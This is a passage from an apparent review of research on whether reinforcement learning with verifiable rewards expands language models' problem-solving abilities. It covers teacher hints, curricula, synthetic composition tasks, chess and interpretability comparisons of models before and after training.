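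### Hints from a stronger model

When a hard problem has no easier version, a hint can have a similar effect. Suppose a solution has two halves, each of which the model finds once in a thousand attempts. The model will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts, but if the prompt contains the first half, it will succeed about once in a thousand. *QuestA* (2025), which adds partial solutions to the prompt, gives a simplified mathematical argument that a suitable hint reduces the number of samples needed for a first success to roughly its square root.

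Zhu and Han's *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports the strongest positive result. Their student model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed all 64 attempts at each of 147 problems in a set of 2,000 competition problems. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on the full set, the model still failed all eight attempts at more than 75% of those 147 problems.

Zhu and Han had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write step-by-step solutions, and kept 128 of the problems it could solve. With no hint, the student solved 2.2% of the original 147 in eight attempts. With the first quarter of the teacher's steps in the prompt, it solved 34%. Training then gradually withdrew the hints:

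1. Each problem starts with a maximum hint equal to the teacher's whole solution.
2. On each visit, the program picks a random number of steps between zero and the current maximum and adds them to the prompt.
3. The student writes eight complete solutions and learns from them by GRPO.
4. If at least half of them are correct, that number of steps becomes the new maximum. Failures never raise it.

By the end of training, about 60% of visits gave no hint. Zhu and Han then tested the models, without hints, on 90 AIME problems, allowing 256 attempts at each. The starting model solved 57.8%, the model trained by ordinary GRPO solved 60.0%, and the model trained with hints solved 70.0%. The model trained with hints therefore solved about nine more problems than the one trained by ordinary GRPO. A smaller student showed the same ten-point advantage.

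To test whether the student had only copied the teacher's methods, Zhu and Han trained another copy to imitate the full solutions to the same 128 problems. Its average pass@1 over nine benchmarks was 39.8%, compared with 47.3% for the model trained with hints and 36.8% for the starting model. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed something beyond imitation, but Zhu and Han report no pass@256 for the imitating model, so it isn't clear how much of the expansion required reinforcement learning.

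Other studies of hints support the same conclusion. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that pass@1024 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 63.6% to 69.7% when a model trained with its own hints, and to 95.2% when it trained with hints from a teacher. GPQA questions normally have four options, so if the study kept that format, more varied guessing could explain part of the rise. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) presents a method that gives hints at the steps where a model gets stuck. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning at every number of attempts, but its lead narrowed as the number grew, as one would expect if part of the gain were sharpening.

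### A curriculum that follows the model's limits

In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported expansion in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem, using three random seeds, and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first success.
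2. Have a teacher write solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts or not at all, and train the model to imitate them.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but still leaves enough on which some rollouts succeed.

After three rounds, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models. Ordinary RLVR, without the teacher's solutions, lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each problem once per model, the starting models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Since 350 problems were unsolved after training, the trained models must also have failed 38 that the starting models had solved. They therefore gained about six problems for each one they lost, whereas ProRL had more losses than gains.

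Much of the improvement may come from the teacher, since Cai and colleagues did not test a model trained on its solutions alone. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 15% of MATH500, while Wu and colleagues measured 31% on AIME 2024 and 85% on MATH500 for ProRL's much smaller starting model. The larger model may have reached its length limit before answering or used a format that the checker rejected. Training that corrected either fault would look like an expansion of what the model can solve. The paper also gives two different pass@1 scores, 46.1% and 63.9%, for the same trained model on MATH500.

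The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are easier to trust, because its starting scores look normal. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved four more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 than it did at the start, and three more of the 30 on AIME 2025. With ordinary RLVR, it solved one more on AIME 2024 and no more on AIME 2025.

### New solutions built from known ideas

Taken at face value, the experiments with star networks and hints show that RLVR can make a small model solve problems it practically never solved before. But people already know how to solve most of these problems.

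In the star networks, a successful model follows one branch to its end, returns to the centre if it was the wrong branch, and tries the next. Programmers call this depth-first search, and introductory textbooks explain it, though using it dependably may be new to the model. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the smaller networks taught the model such routines as single skills, so that it could search among a few useful routines instead of an enormous number of token sequences.

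Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL's gains on graph colouring, boxnet and arc_1d may likewise come from combining known steps more reliably and learning the required format, and neither of these requires a new abstraction.

For the AIME problems, the ideas in the hints came from a teacher that could already solve the training problems. This limits what the method can do in research, because no teacher can supply the first half of a proof that nobody has found. Easier versions of an unsolved problem may still exist, and a model could learn from those without a teacher, as it did with the star networks.

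Like the earlier pass@k comparisons, these results don't show which concepts the models used. Researchers also can't easily tell which ideas a model learned in pretraining when nobody knows exactly what its training data contained.

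## Experiments in which everything the model has seen is known

A method that a model uses only after RLVR may have been absent from its pretraining text or just rare in it. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data would fill about 15 billion pages of a thousand tokens each. A method found on one page in a hundred million would be on about 150 pages, possibly under several names.

Researchers can reduce this doubt with artificial tasks. They invent rules that exist nowhere else, teach a model to use them one at a time, and then apply reinforcement learning to problems that need several rules at once. In the strictest experiments, they also train the model from scratch on text they generated, so they know every example it learned from.

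### Applying one invented function after another

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model trained on two functions separately can learn from rewards to apply one to the result of the other. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, the code of one function at a time and asked for the function's output on a given string. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and trained the model to reproduce the solutions, so it had to apply each function from its name alone.

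Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward only for the correct final string. Let *g* be func_16, which deletes adjacent repeated letters, and let *f* be another of the 25 functions, which adds the reversed string to the end. For the input "tiheass",

$$g(\text{tiheass})=\text{tiheas},\qquad f(g(\text{tiheass}))=\text{tiheassaehit}.$$

Applying the functions in the wrong order gives "tiheasaehit", which is one letter shorter and gets no reward. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on pairs of functions from one set and tested it on combinations of the other functions, so it could not have memorised the answers.

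| Functions in the test problem | After RL on single functions | After RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Under 25% | 64% |
| 3 | Near zero | 27% |
| 4 | Near zero | About 15% |

Training on single functions brought the model to about 90% on single functions but taught it little about combining them. Training on pairs also helped with combinations of three and four functions, which the model had not seen in training. Rewards also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues used the same pairs for rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions, the model reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on combinations of three.

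The model's skill weakened as the number of functions grew. If errors are independent, its score of 64% on pairs corresponds to about 80% accuracy per function, and at that rate it should have solved 51% of triples and 41% of problems with four functions. It may have struggled with the longer strings that some functions produce. Before the training on pairs, more than half of its responses to triples ignored the composition completely. After the training, none did, and the most common failure was a mistake in carrying out a single function.

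On hard problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found that the lead shrank with more attempts on competition mathematics, but their base models could already solve many of those problems.

Some of the skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on the string functions alone, it solved 35%. A model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, so practice in combining steps did not make up for missing steps.

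However, the experiment doesn't establish that reinforcement learning taught Llama to compose functions for the first time. Llama's earlier training data surely included nested function calls in ordinary computer code. The first stage of the experiment then gave it about 116,000 examples that each used only one function, which may have taught it to ignore a second. Reinforcement learning might have only undone that habit.

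### How a model gets its first successful combination

Other experiments also suggest that practising skills separately is not enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one was needed for the next. Training on chains of two raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 46% to 74%, and accuracy also rose at three other model sizes. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on the separate skills helped less with the combinations.

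*Select and Improve* (2026) seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Its model could already solve short algebra problems and was then trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. It improved substantially if it had first imitated some worked chains of two, but otherwise did not improve at all. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes got right, whereas a model that cannot chain two problems will hardly ever get a reward on a chain of three to five. Either a few worked examples or an easier starting point could supply the first successes.

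The form of a combination also affects how well models learn it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the expressions that models wrote for Countdown during reinforcement learning. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to build expressions of new shapes. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions like a − (b ÷ (c − d)), where the nesting is all on the right.

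Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used questions about fictional people to rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning only helps a model recall facts. A typical question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching, and the prompt contains a short article about everyone in the fictional world. After training on 10,000 such questions, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 56% to 131% higher on tests about the real world. The invented facts were useless for those tests, so the model must have become better at linking facts. However, it may have learned how to link facts in pretraining, and reinforcement learning may only have made it more consistent.

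### A made-up language with every step on record

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, dealt with this problem by training a small transformer from scratch. They also argue that it is hard to tell how much of Yuan and colleagues' result comes from patterns of composition that Llama had already learned.

Their artificial language has 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one of up to three fixed strings, and no string belongs to two letters, so a string can contract to only one letter. In one version, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* to *nd* and *s* to *iq*. The word *ndiq* can then be reduced to *a* in three steps:

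$$\text{ndiq}\to\text{qiq}\to\text{qs}\to\text{a}.$$

The pretraining text contained only random chains of 5 to 50 steps, and each step applied one rule in one direction. In reinforcement learning, the model received a long word and had to reduce it to the single letter the program had built it from. The model earned a reward if it ended with the right letter and each line began with the word that ended the previous line. The program did not check whether the steps obeyed the rules.

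A limit of 256 tokens made some problems impossible to solve one rule at a time. In the easiest of five groups, a solution that applied one rule at a time just fit within the limit. It was one step too long in the second group and two steps too long in the third. Training used only these three groups. The other two groups were harder still.

The pretrained model attempted 16 problems in each group, 1,024 times per problem. It solved ten problems in the easiest group, three in the second, one in the third and none in the last two. It failed all 32,768 attempts in those two groups, so its average success rate there was, with 95% confidence, below about one in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems in these groups with 16 attempts per problem. By the pass@k test, reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems the model could solve, and in this experiment the contents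 of the pretraining text are known.

The model had started taking two kinds of shortcut to fit its solutions within the limit. A macro contraction combines several successive steps into one, such as going directly from *qiq* to *a*. A parallel contraction applies separate rules at the same time, such as going from *ndiq* to *qs*. Neither kind of step appeared in the pretraining text. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule contractions. Parallel contractions became common later.

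The model found new macros most rapidly around round 10,000, and by the end most of the macros it wrote were ones it had used before. The macros meet part of the test for a new concept because the model applies them as single units in many problems. But each macro does only what a series of known rules would do, and with a longer token limit the pretrained model might have solved the same problems without macros.

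### Exploration or filtering

Reinforcement learning could have led the model to these shortcuts by making it try more unusual steps or by keeping the right ones among those it tried. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning on the same problems. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first and then levelled off. The resulting model wrote many steps that were absent from pretraining, but most of them broke the rules of the language. Reinforcement learning produced far more valid shortcuts and far fewer false ones, so the methods differed mainly in how well they filtered out invalid steps.

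GRPO can filter steps in this way because it also learns from failures. Suppose that *n* of the *G* attempts at a problem succeed, and that a certain step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside the limits on update size and the KL penalty, GRPO makes the step more or less common according to the sign of

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a false step appears in one success and both failures. The fraction of successes containing the step minus the fraction of failures containing it is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step rarer. Rejection fine-tuning keeps both successes and trains the model to copy everything in them, including the false step. If a valid macro appears in both successes and neither failure, the difference is +1, and GRPO makes the macro more common.

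It is unclear whether the model could see the target letter. The main text says it received only the word to be reduced, but an appendix says it was also given the target letter. If it was, it could have earned the reward with a single false step straight to that letter, so it is harder to explain why false steps stayed rare.

### Why the order of the pretraining text mattered

Macros did not appear after every kind of pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining text favoured contractions over expansions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, choosing evenly among them gives a contraction 25% of the time. Giving contractions four times the weight, as in the main experiment, raises this to 57%. The extra weight also makes consecutive contractions more common, so the pretraining text more often shows a word being reduced over several steps.

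The model trained with an even choice never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions. To test whether it just needed more contractions, the researchers trained another model on a text with as many contractions as one of the more successful versions, but fewer in a row. This model did about as badly. Reinforcement learning thus created steps absent from pretraining, but only when pretraining had shown how contractions could follow one another.

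Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, by having it simplify logical circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and taught the model to remove one operation at a time. With a limit of 128 tokens, this method was enough for short circuits but not for longer ones, which the model rarely solved even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 longer circuits in 16 attempts, and every step in these solutions was valid.

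The shortcuts worked with variable names that the model had not seen in training, and one worked in a form that training had never required. In the table, ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", so Y ⊕ Y is always false.

| Shortcut | Required in RL training | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y ⊕ not-Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
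| X or (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first three shortcuts remove a part of the circuit that is always true or always false. The model never used the fourth, which depends on a different idea. All four follow from textbook logic, so in this part of the study the model learned shortcuts that people already knew, although they had not appeared in its earlier answers.

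### How much pretraining has to supply

For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also trained small models from scratch, on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

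On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, provided that the training problems were just beyond the pretraining range, with 11 to 14 operations. This training even helped on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning can therefore either sharpen the same model's existing abilities or expand them, depending on how hard the problems are.

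In a second experiment, the pretraining text contained problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in zoos, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in schools. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the model could not transfer its skill to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, though 1% of 10 billion tokens could still mean tens of millions of tokens of practice.

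Zhang and colleagues compared the structure of correct solutions in the two settings. They found that the model mostly reused familiar patterns for short problems and built more new ones for long problems. Each new pattern was still an arrangement of arithmetic operations the model had already learned.

The researchers also tried further imitation training, known as mid-training, on 11-to-14-operation problems before reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, this combination did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning seems to make better use of computation once the model has some ability to solve the problems.

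### Changing the starting probability

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) controlled the starting point more directly. The researchers chose a famous film quotation, measured how often several models produced it, and then rewarded the models only for producing it word for word.

| Model | Before training | After training |
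|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 in 10,000 samples | 0% |

Qwen3-8B was the largest of the four models, so size did not explain the differences. After Clay and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B the quotation by imitation, it produced the quotation 43% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 100%. They also trained all four models to suppress the quotation, which lowered the rate to 0%, and reinforcement learning never brought it back.

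They then gave partial credit according to how few letters the model would have to change to get the quotation right. Developers call this a dense reward because even imperfect attempts receive useful feedback. Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% with this reward, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward.

The effect was larger on a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

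$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0.$$

The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). Setting the first factor to zero gives 67 pairs and setting the second to zero gives 51. The pair (0, 0) appears in both lists, so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the answer on 3.9% of its attempts. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10%. When training instead gave partial credit for five steps of the known solution, with another language model as the judge, the rate rose to 92%.

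Clay and colleagues conclude that an accurate and sufficiently dense reward can teach behaviour that the base model has practically no chance of producing, but their successes don't quite show this. The base model already solved one of the problems on 3.9% of its attempts, which gives it a pass@128 of more than 99%. The best test is the version of the model in which they had suppressed the answer to 0%. Partial credit raised that model's average reward to about 0.6, so it learned some of the steps, but it never gave the correct answer.

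### Learning to program in an unfamiliar language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence for dense rewards. Sun and colleagues turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game, into a small programming language. Robots in the game carry strips of coloured tape, and the player builds a factory that accepts some robots and rejects others. A program can only remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, or send the robot to another part of the factory. Both the written language and the puzzles were new, so no model could have seen them in pretraining.

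In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues then trained the model in two phases:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test tapes that the program sorted correctly. The model learned to write partly working programs, but almost none passed every test.
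2. The reward then changed to all or nothing. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs succeeded. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term for rapid improvement after a long period with little visible progress. At 768 rollouts per step, the 450 steps produced about 350,000 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have given the model about 35 correct programs to learn from. As in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the plateau did not mark the limit of what the model could learn.

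On a harder family of puzzles, the model learned with partial credit to pass some of the tests but never wrote a fully correct program. Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they involved a similar idea. The model was prepared for the family it eventually mastered by practice on recognising other colour patterns, but not by practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as digits of a number.

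The winning programs were new to the model, and neither the language nor the puzzles had existed before. But a factory can track how much of a sequence it has found by sending the robot to a different place after each matching colour, and computer scientists have used this idea, called a finite-state machine, for decades. The model learned to build one from two unusual kinds of part, which is an impressive new combination but doesn't require a concept that people lack.

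### Language models at chess

Chess is a useful comparison because AlphaZero has already shown that reinforcement learning can go beyond human play in the game. The chess models in *Transcendence*, which Zhang and colleagues trained only to imitate, show how far a model can get without reinforcement learning. To control the training data, the researchers took about a billion online games and removed every game involving players above a certain rating. Each model had 50 million parameters and received the moves as text, without a picture of the board.

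| Highest-rated players in the training data | Model's approximate rating at very low temperature |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1500 |
| 1300 | 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear improvement on its sources |

The ratings come from 300 games per model against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

A low temperature makes the model favour the most popular move more strongly. Suppose half of the players find the best move and the rest are split evenly among five blunders. At half the normal temperature, the model squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the best move from 50% to 83%. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, very low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

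To find out why the third model failed to improve, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found less variety in the higher-rated group. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble an error-prone 2000-rated player in the same way. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. A model rated 1500 is also far below grandmaster level.

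In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play chess with reinforcement learning, and all of the models stopped improving far below expert level. Dense rewards, from a separate chess network that scored the models' moves, often worked better than all-or-nothing rewards but did not remove the plateau. After further tests, Hwang and colleagues attributed the plateau to the models' weak understanding of chess after pretraining, which reinforcement learning alone might not be able to correct. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning considerably improved the chess of an 8-billion-parameter model, though not to a level where the question of superhuman concepts arises.

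AlphaZero began with no understanding of chess, so a poor start does not prevent every kind of reinforcement learning from succeeding. But AlphaZero also used search, and good feedback without search was not enough to bring the language models to expert play. The plateau is evidence about these training methods and does not show a limit on language models in general.

### New combinations and new concepts

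Nearly all the successes in these experiments are new combinations. The models learned to nest functions, chain arithmetic operations and assemble factories from known parts. The macros in Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial language come closest to new concepts, since the model formed them without examples and kept using them as single steps. But people can easily understand these macros, so they are more like a student's own shorthand than a concept that can't be taught.

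Two studies looked more directly for new ideas. *OMEGA* tested models on mathematics problems that called for a different strategy from the one they had practised, and accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that predict the path of a ball bouncing inside a moving container. It solved 60% to 70% of new problems that combined skills it had learned separately, such as accounting for gravity and for a moving container. But its success rate was near zero when the starting conditions made the ball repeat the same path forever, which called for a different kind of solution.

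In both studies, the models trained on problems that ordinary methods could solve and were then tested on problems that needed a new idea. They were never rewarded for finding that idea, so the failures show only that it did not emerge as a side effect of other training. They don't show what would happen if a model trained on problems that needed the new idea and occasionally solved one.

A new concept can also be hard to recognise. Abdulsalam and colleagues classify a shortcut by comparing the word before it with the word after it. If a model found a numerical property of a word that revealed the final letter directly, and used it to skip to the answer, they would count the skip as a macro, because a series of known rules reaches the same answer. The written step would look like a compressed version of familiar reasoning even if the network had computed it in an entirely different way.

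## What changes inside the network and in the written reasoning

Written steps can't show how a network computed them, so researchers also compare the network before and after reinforcement learning. Training doesn't alter the architecture, so every weight and activation in the trained model has a counterpart in the base model. A new concept should appear as a feature that the base model lacks and that the trained model uses to reach correct answers on many different problems. A feature that only represents a convention people designed, such as an answer format, wouldn't count as new to people.

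### How many weights change

The simplest comparison subtracts the model's weights before reinforcement learning from its weights afterward. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for ten models and seven training algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, and found that reinforcement learning had changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more than 70% of weights stayed at their initial values, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed weights throughout the network. Repeating the training while updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced practically the same model.

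A concept doesn't need many weights, so these figures don't rule out new concepts. Qwen2.5-3B has about three billion weights, and each of its layers passes on 2,048 activations. A neuron needs about 2,048 weights to detect a pattern in those activations and another 2,048 to pass on the result. Together these are roughly one in 700,000 of the model's weights, so changing 5% of the weights leaves room for tens of thousands of new features.

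Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices and were nearly full-rank, so they could affect the response to almost any pattern of activity. A full-rank change can be very sparse. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix alters 0.05% of its entries but affects every input direction.

Nguyen and colleagues closely approximated four RLVR-trained models while keeping the base model's features fixed, which is better evidence that most features stay the same. Researchers have to look at the activations to find out which ones change.

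### Finding features that have no name yet

A probe like the ones that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero can only look for a concept that someone has already defined. A sparse dictionary doesn't need a definition. It is a small network that learns to describe each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

$$x\approx b+\sum_f z_f\,d_f.$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature *f*, $z_f$ is its strength, and almost all the strengths are zero. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and try to work out what it represents.

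To compare two models, they can train one dictionary on both. Each feature then has one strength but two directions, one for each model, and the lengths of these directions show how much each model uses the feature:

$$s_f=\frac{\|d_f^{\text{trained}}\|}{\|d_f^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_f^{\text{trained}}\|}.$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that only the trained model does.

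Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, applied this measure to two Qwen models. They trained one copy of each by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning, on the same mathematics data. Most features scored near 0.5 in every comparison. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features with scores above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced very few close to 1. The features most specific to the RL-trained model kept changing until near the end of training.

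Shi and colleagues then looked for the features behind the RL-trained models' better results outside mathematics. They took questions that only the RL-trained model answered correctly and kept the features that were stronger in that model on all five test sets. This left 50 features for one model and 16 for the other. Switching these features off in the RL-trained models made 14% to 46% of the correct answers wrong. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers.

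Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but didn't normally use it. These percentages are weaker evidence for that than they appear. The questions were multiple-choice and were selected because the base models had failed them, so an intervention that just shuffled the answers among four options would correct about a quarter of them. The largest gain outside mathematics was on CommonsenseQA, where the base model scored 20.1%, about what guessing would give on questions with five options. That model may have learned to answer in a usable way rather than to reason better about everyday life.

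### Formatting, templates and reasoning

In another study, much of the change involved formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They trained a single dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints, so each feature had the same direction in every one. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. Features that responded to arithmetic operators, the markers around formulas, and the beginnings of paragraphs and reasoning steps grew stronger, while those that responded to things like the units and objects in a problem weakened.

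Du and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while it writes. They added the strengthened features to the base model:

| Share of responses | Base model | Base model with steering | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| In the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored the format, so the model had mostly learned to format answers it could already work out.

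Training for 2,000 more steps also improved the reasoning, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal substantially lowered the trained model's accuracy, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation that must continue over many steps, which a constant push in one direction can't reproduce.

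The method could easily miss a new concept. Its dictionary was trained on activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, so a concept the network forms halfway through a solution might have no direction in the dictionary.

The clearest examples of features found only after reinforcement learning come from tool use. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained to call external tools. They used a type of dictionary described in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which reserves some features for each model by fixing the other model's direction for those features at zero. In a test with 40 prompts, strengthening one reserved feature made the trained model name a correct tool 65 percentage points more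 often.

The features that best distinguished tool use from ordinary text detected the template for a tool call, not a general idea of using tools. The template may have been new to the model, but people designed it. The dictionary's reserved section also guarantees that some features will look exclusive to one model. When Shportko and colleagues trained a dictionary without a reserved section, the features more associated with the trained model did not form a separate group. Passing the trained model's activations through the dictionaries, without strengthening any feature, raised the model's average score from 19% to 50%. A better score after an intervention therefore doesn't prove that the intervention supplied a missing ability.

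### Learning when to use an ability

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the effect of reasoning training from a handful of directions. Their RL-trained models were four versions of Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained directly from Qwen2.5 base models. The method has three steps:

1. A very small dictionary sorts the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. These correspond to operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
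2. For each category, an optimiser finds a direction that makes the base model more likely to write what the trained model writes at points where the two disagree.
3. Both models then work on a new problem together. Where they agree on the next token, the program writes it. Where they disagree, the trained model's activations select a category, the program adds that category's direction to the base model, and the base model chooses the token.

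The table shows some of the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH500.

| Trained model | Test | Base | Steered base | Trained | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | MATH500 | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | MATH500 | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
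| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across all tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models while changing only 5% to 12% of tokens. It recovered about 11% on average for models that had learned from written reasoning, including one that was later trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, and that imitating a stronger model can teach new operations. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation expanded the range of problems a model could solve, while RLVR mostly did not.

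The choice of operation matters. When Venhoff and colleagues picked categories at random, the recovered share fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two model pairs they tested. With random directions, the steered model did worse than the base model.

But the steered base model still depends on the trained one, which runs alongside it and determines where and how to intervene. These interventions could carry enough information to dictate the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that there are too few of them. Sixty interventions in 1,000 tokens, each chosen from 15 categories, could convey up to about 230 bits, and a whole number below 1,000 needs only ten. The system probably doesn't pass on answers this way, since nobody trained it to.

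Knowing when to do something can also be a concept. Every chess player knows how to give up a queen, but one grandmaster seems to have learned from AlphaZero a new kind of position in which to do it. If a trained model recognised a kind of mathematical situation that nobody had noticed, and responded with an ordinary change of variables, Venhoff and colleagues' method would count the change of variables as an old operation and the recognition as learning when to use it. Because their categories describe broad habits of reasoning, the results show that most of the improvement on these tests needs no new operations, but are much weaker evidence about whether the trained model recognises new patterns.

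The method also leaves 40% to 51% of the gap unexplained for the two largest RL-trained models on the harder tests. The directions may be imperfect, or these models may have learned something that a few directions can't represent.

### New attention heads

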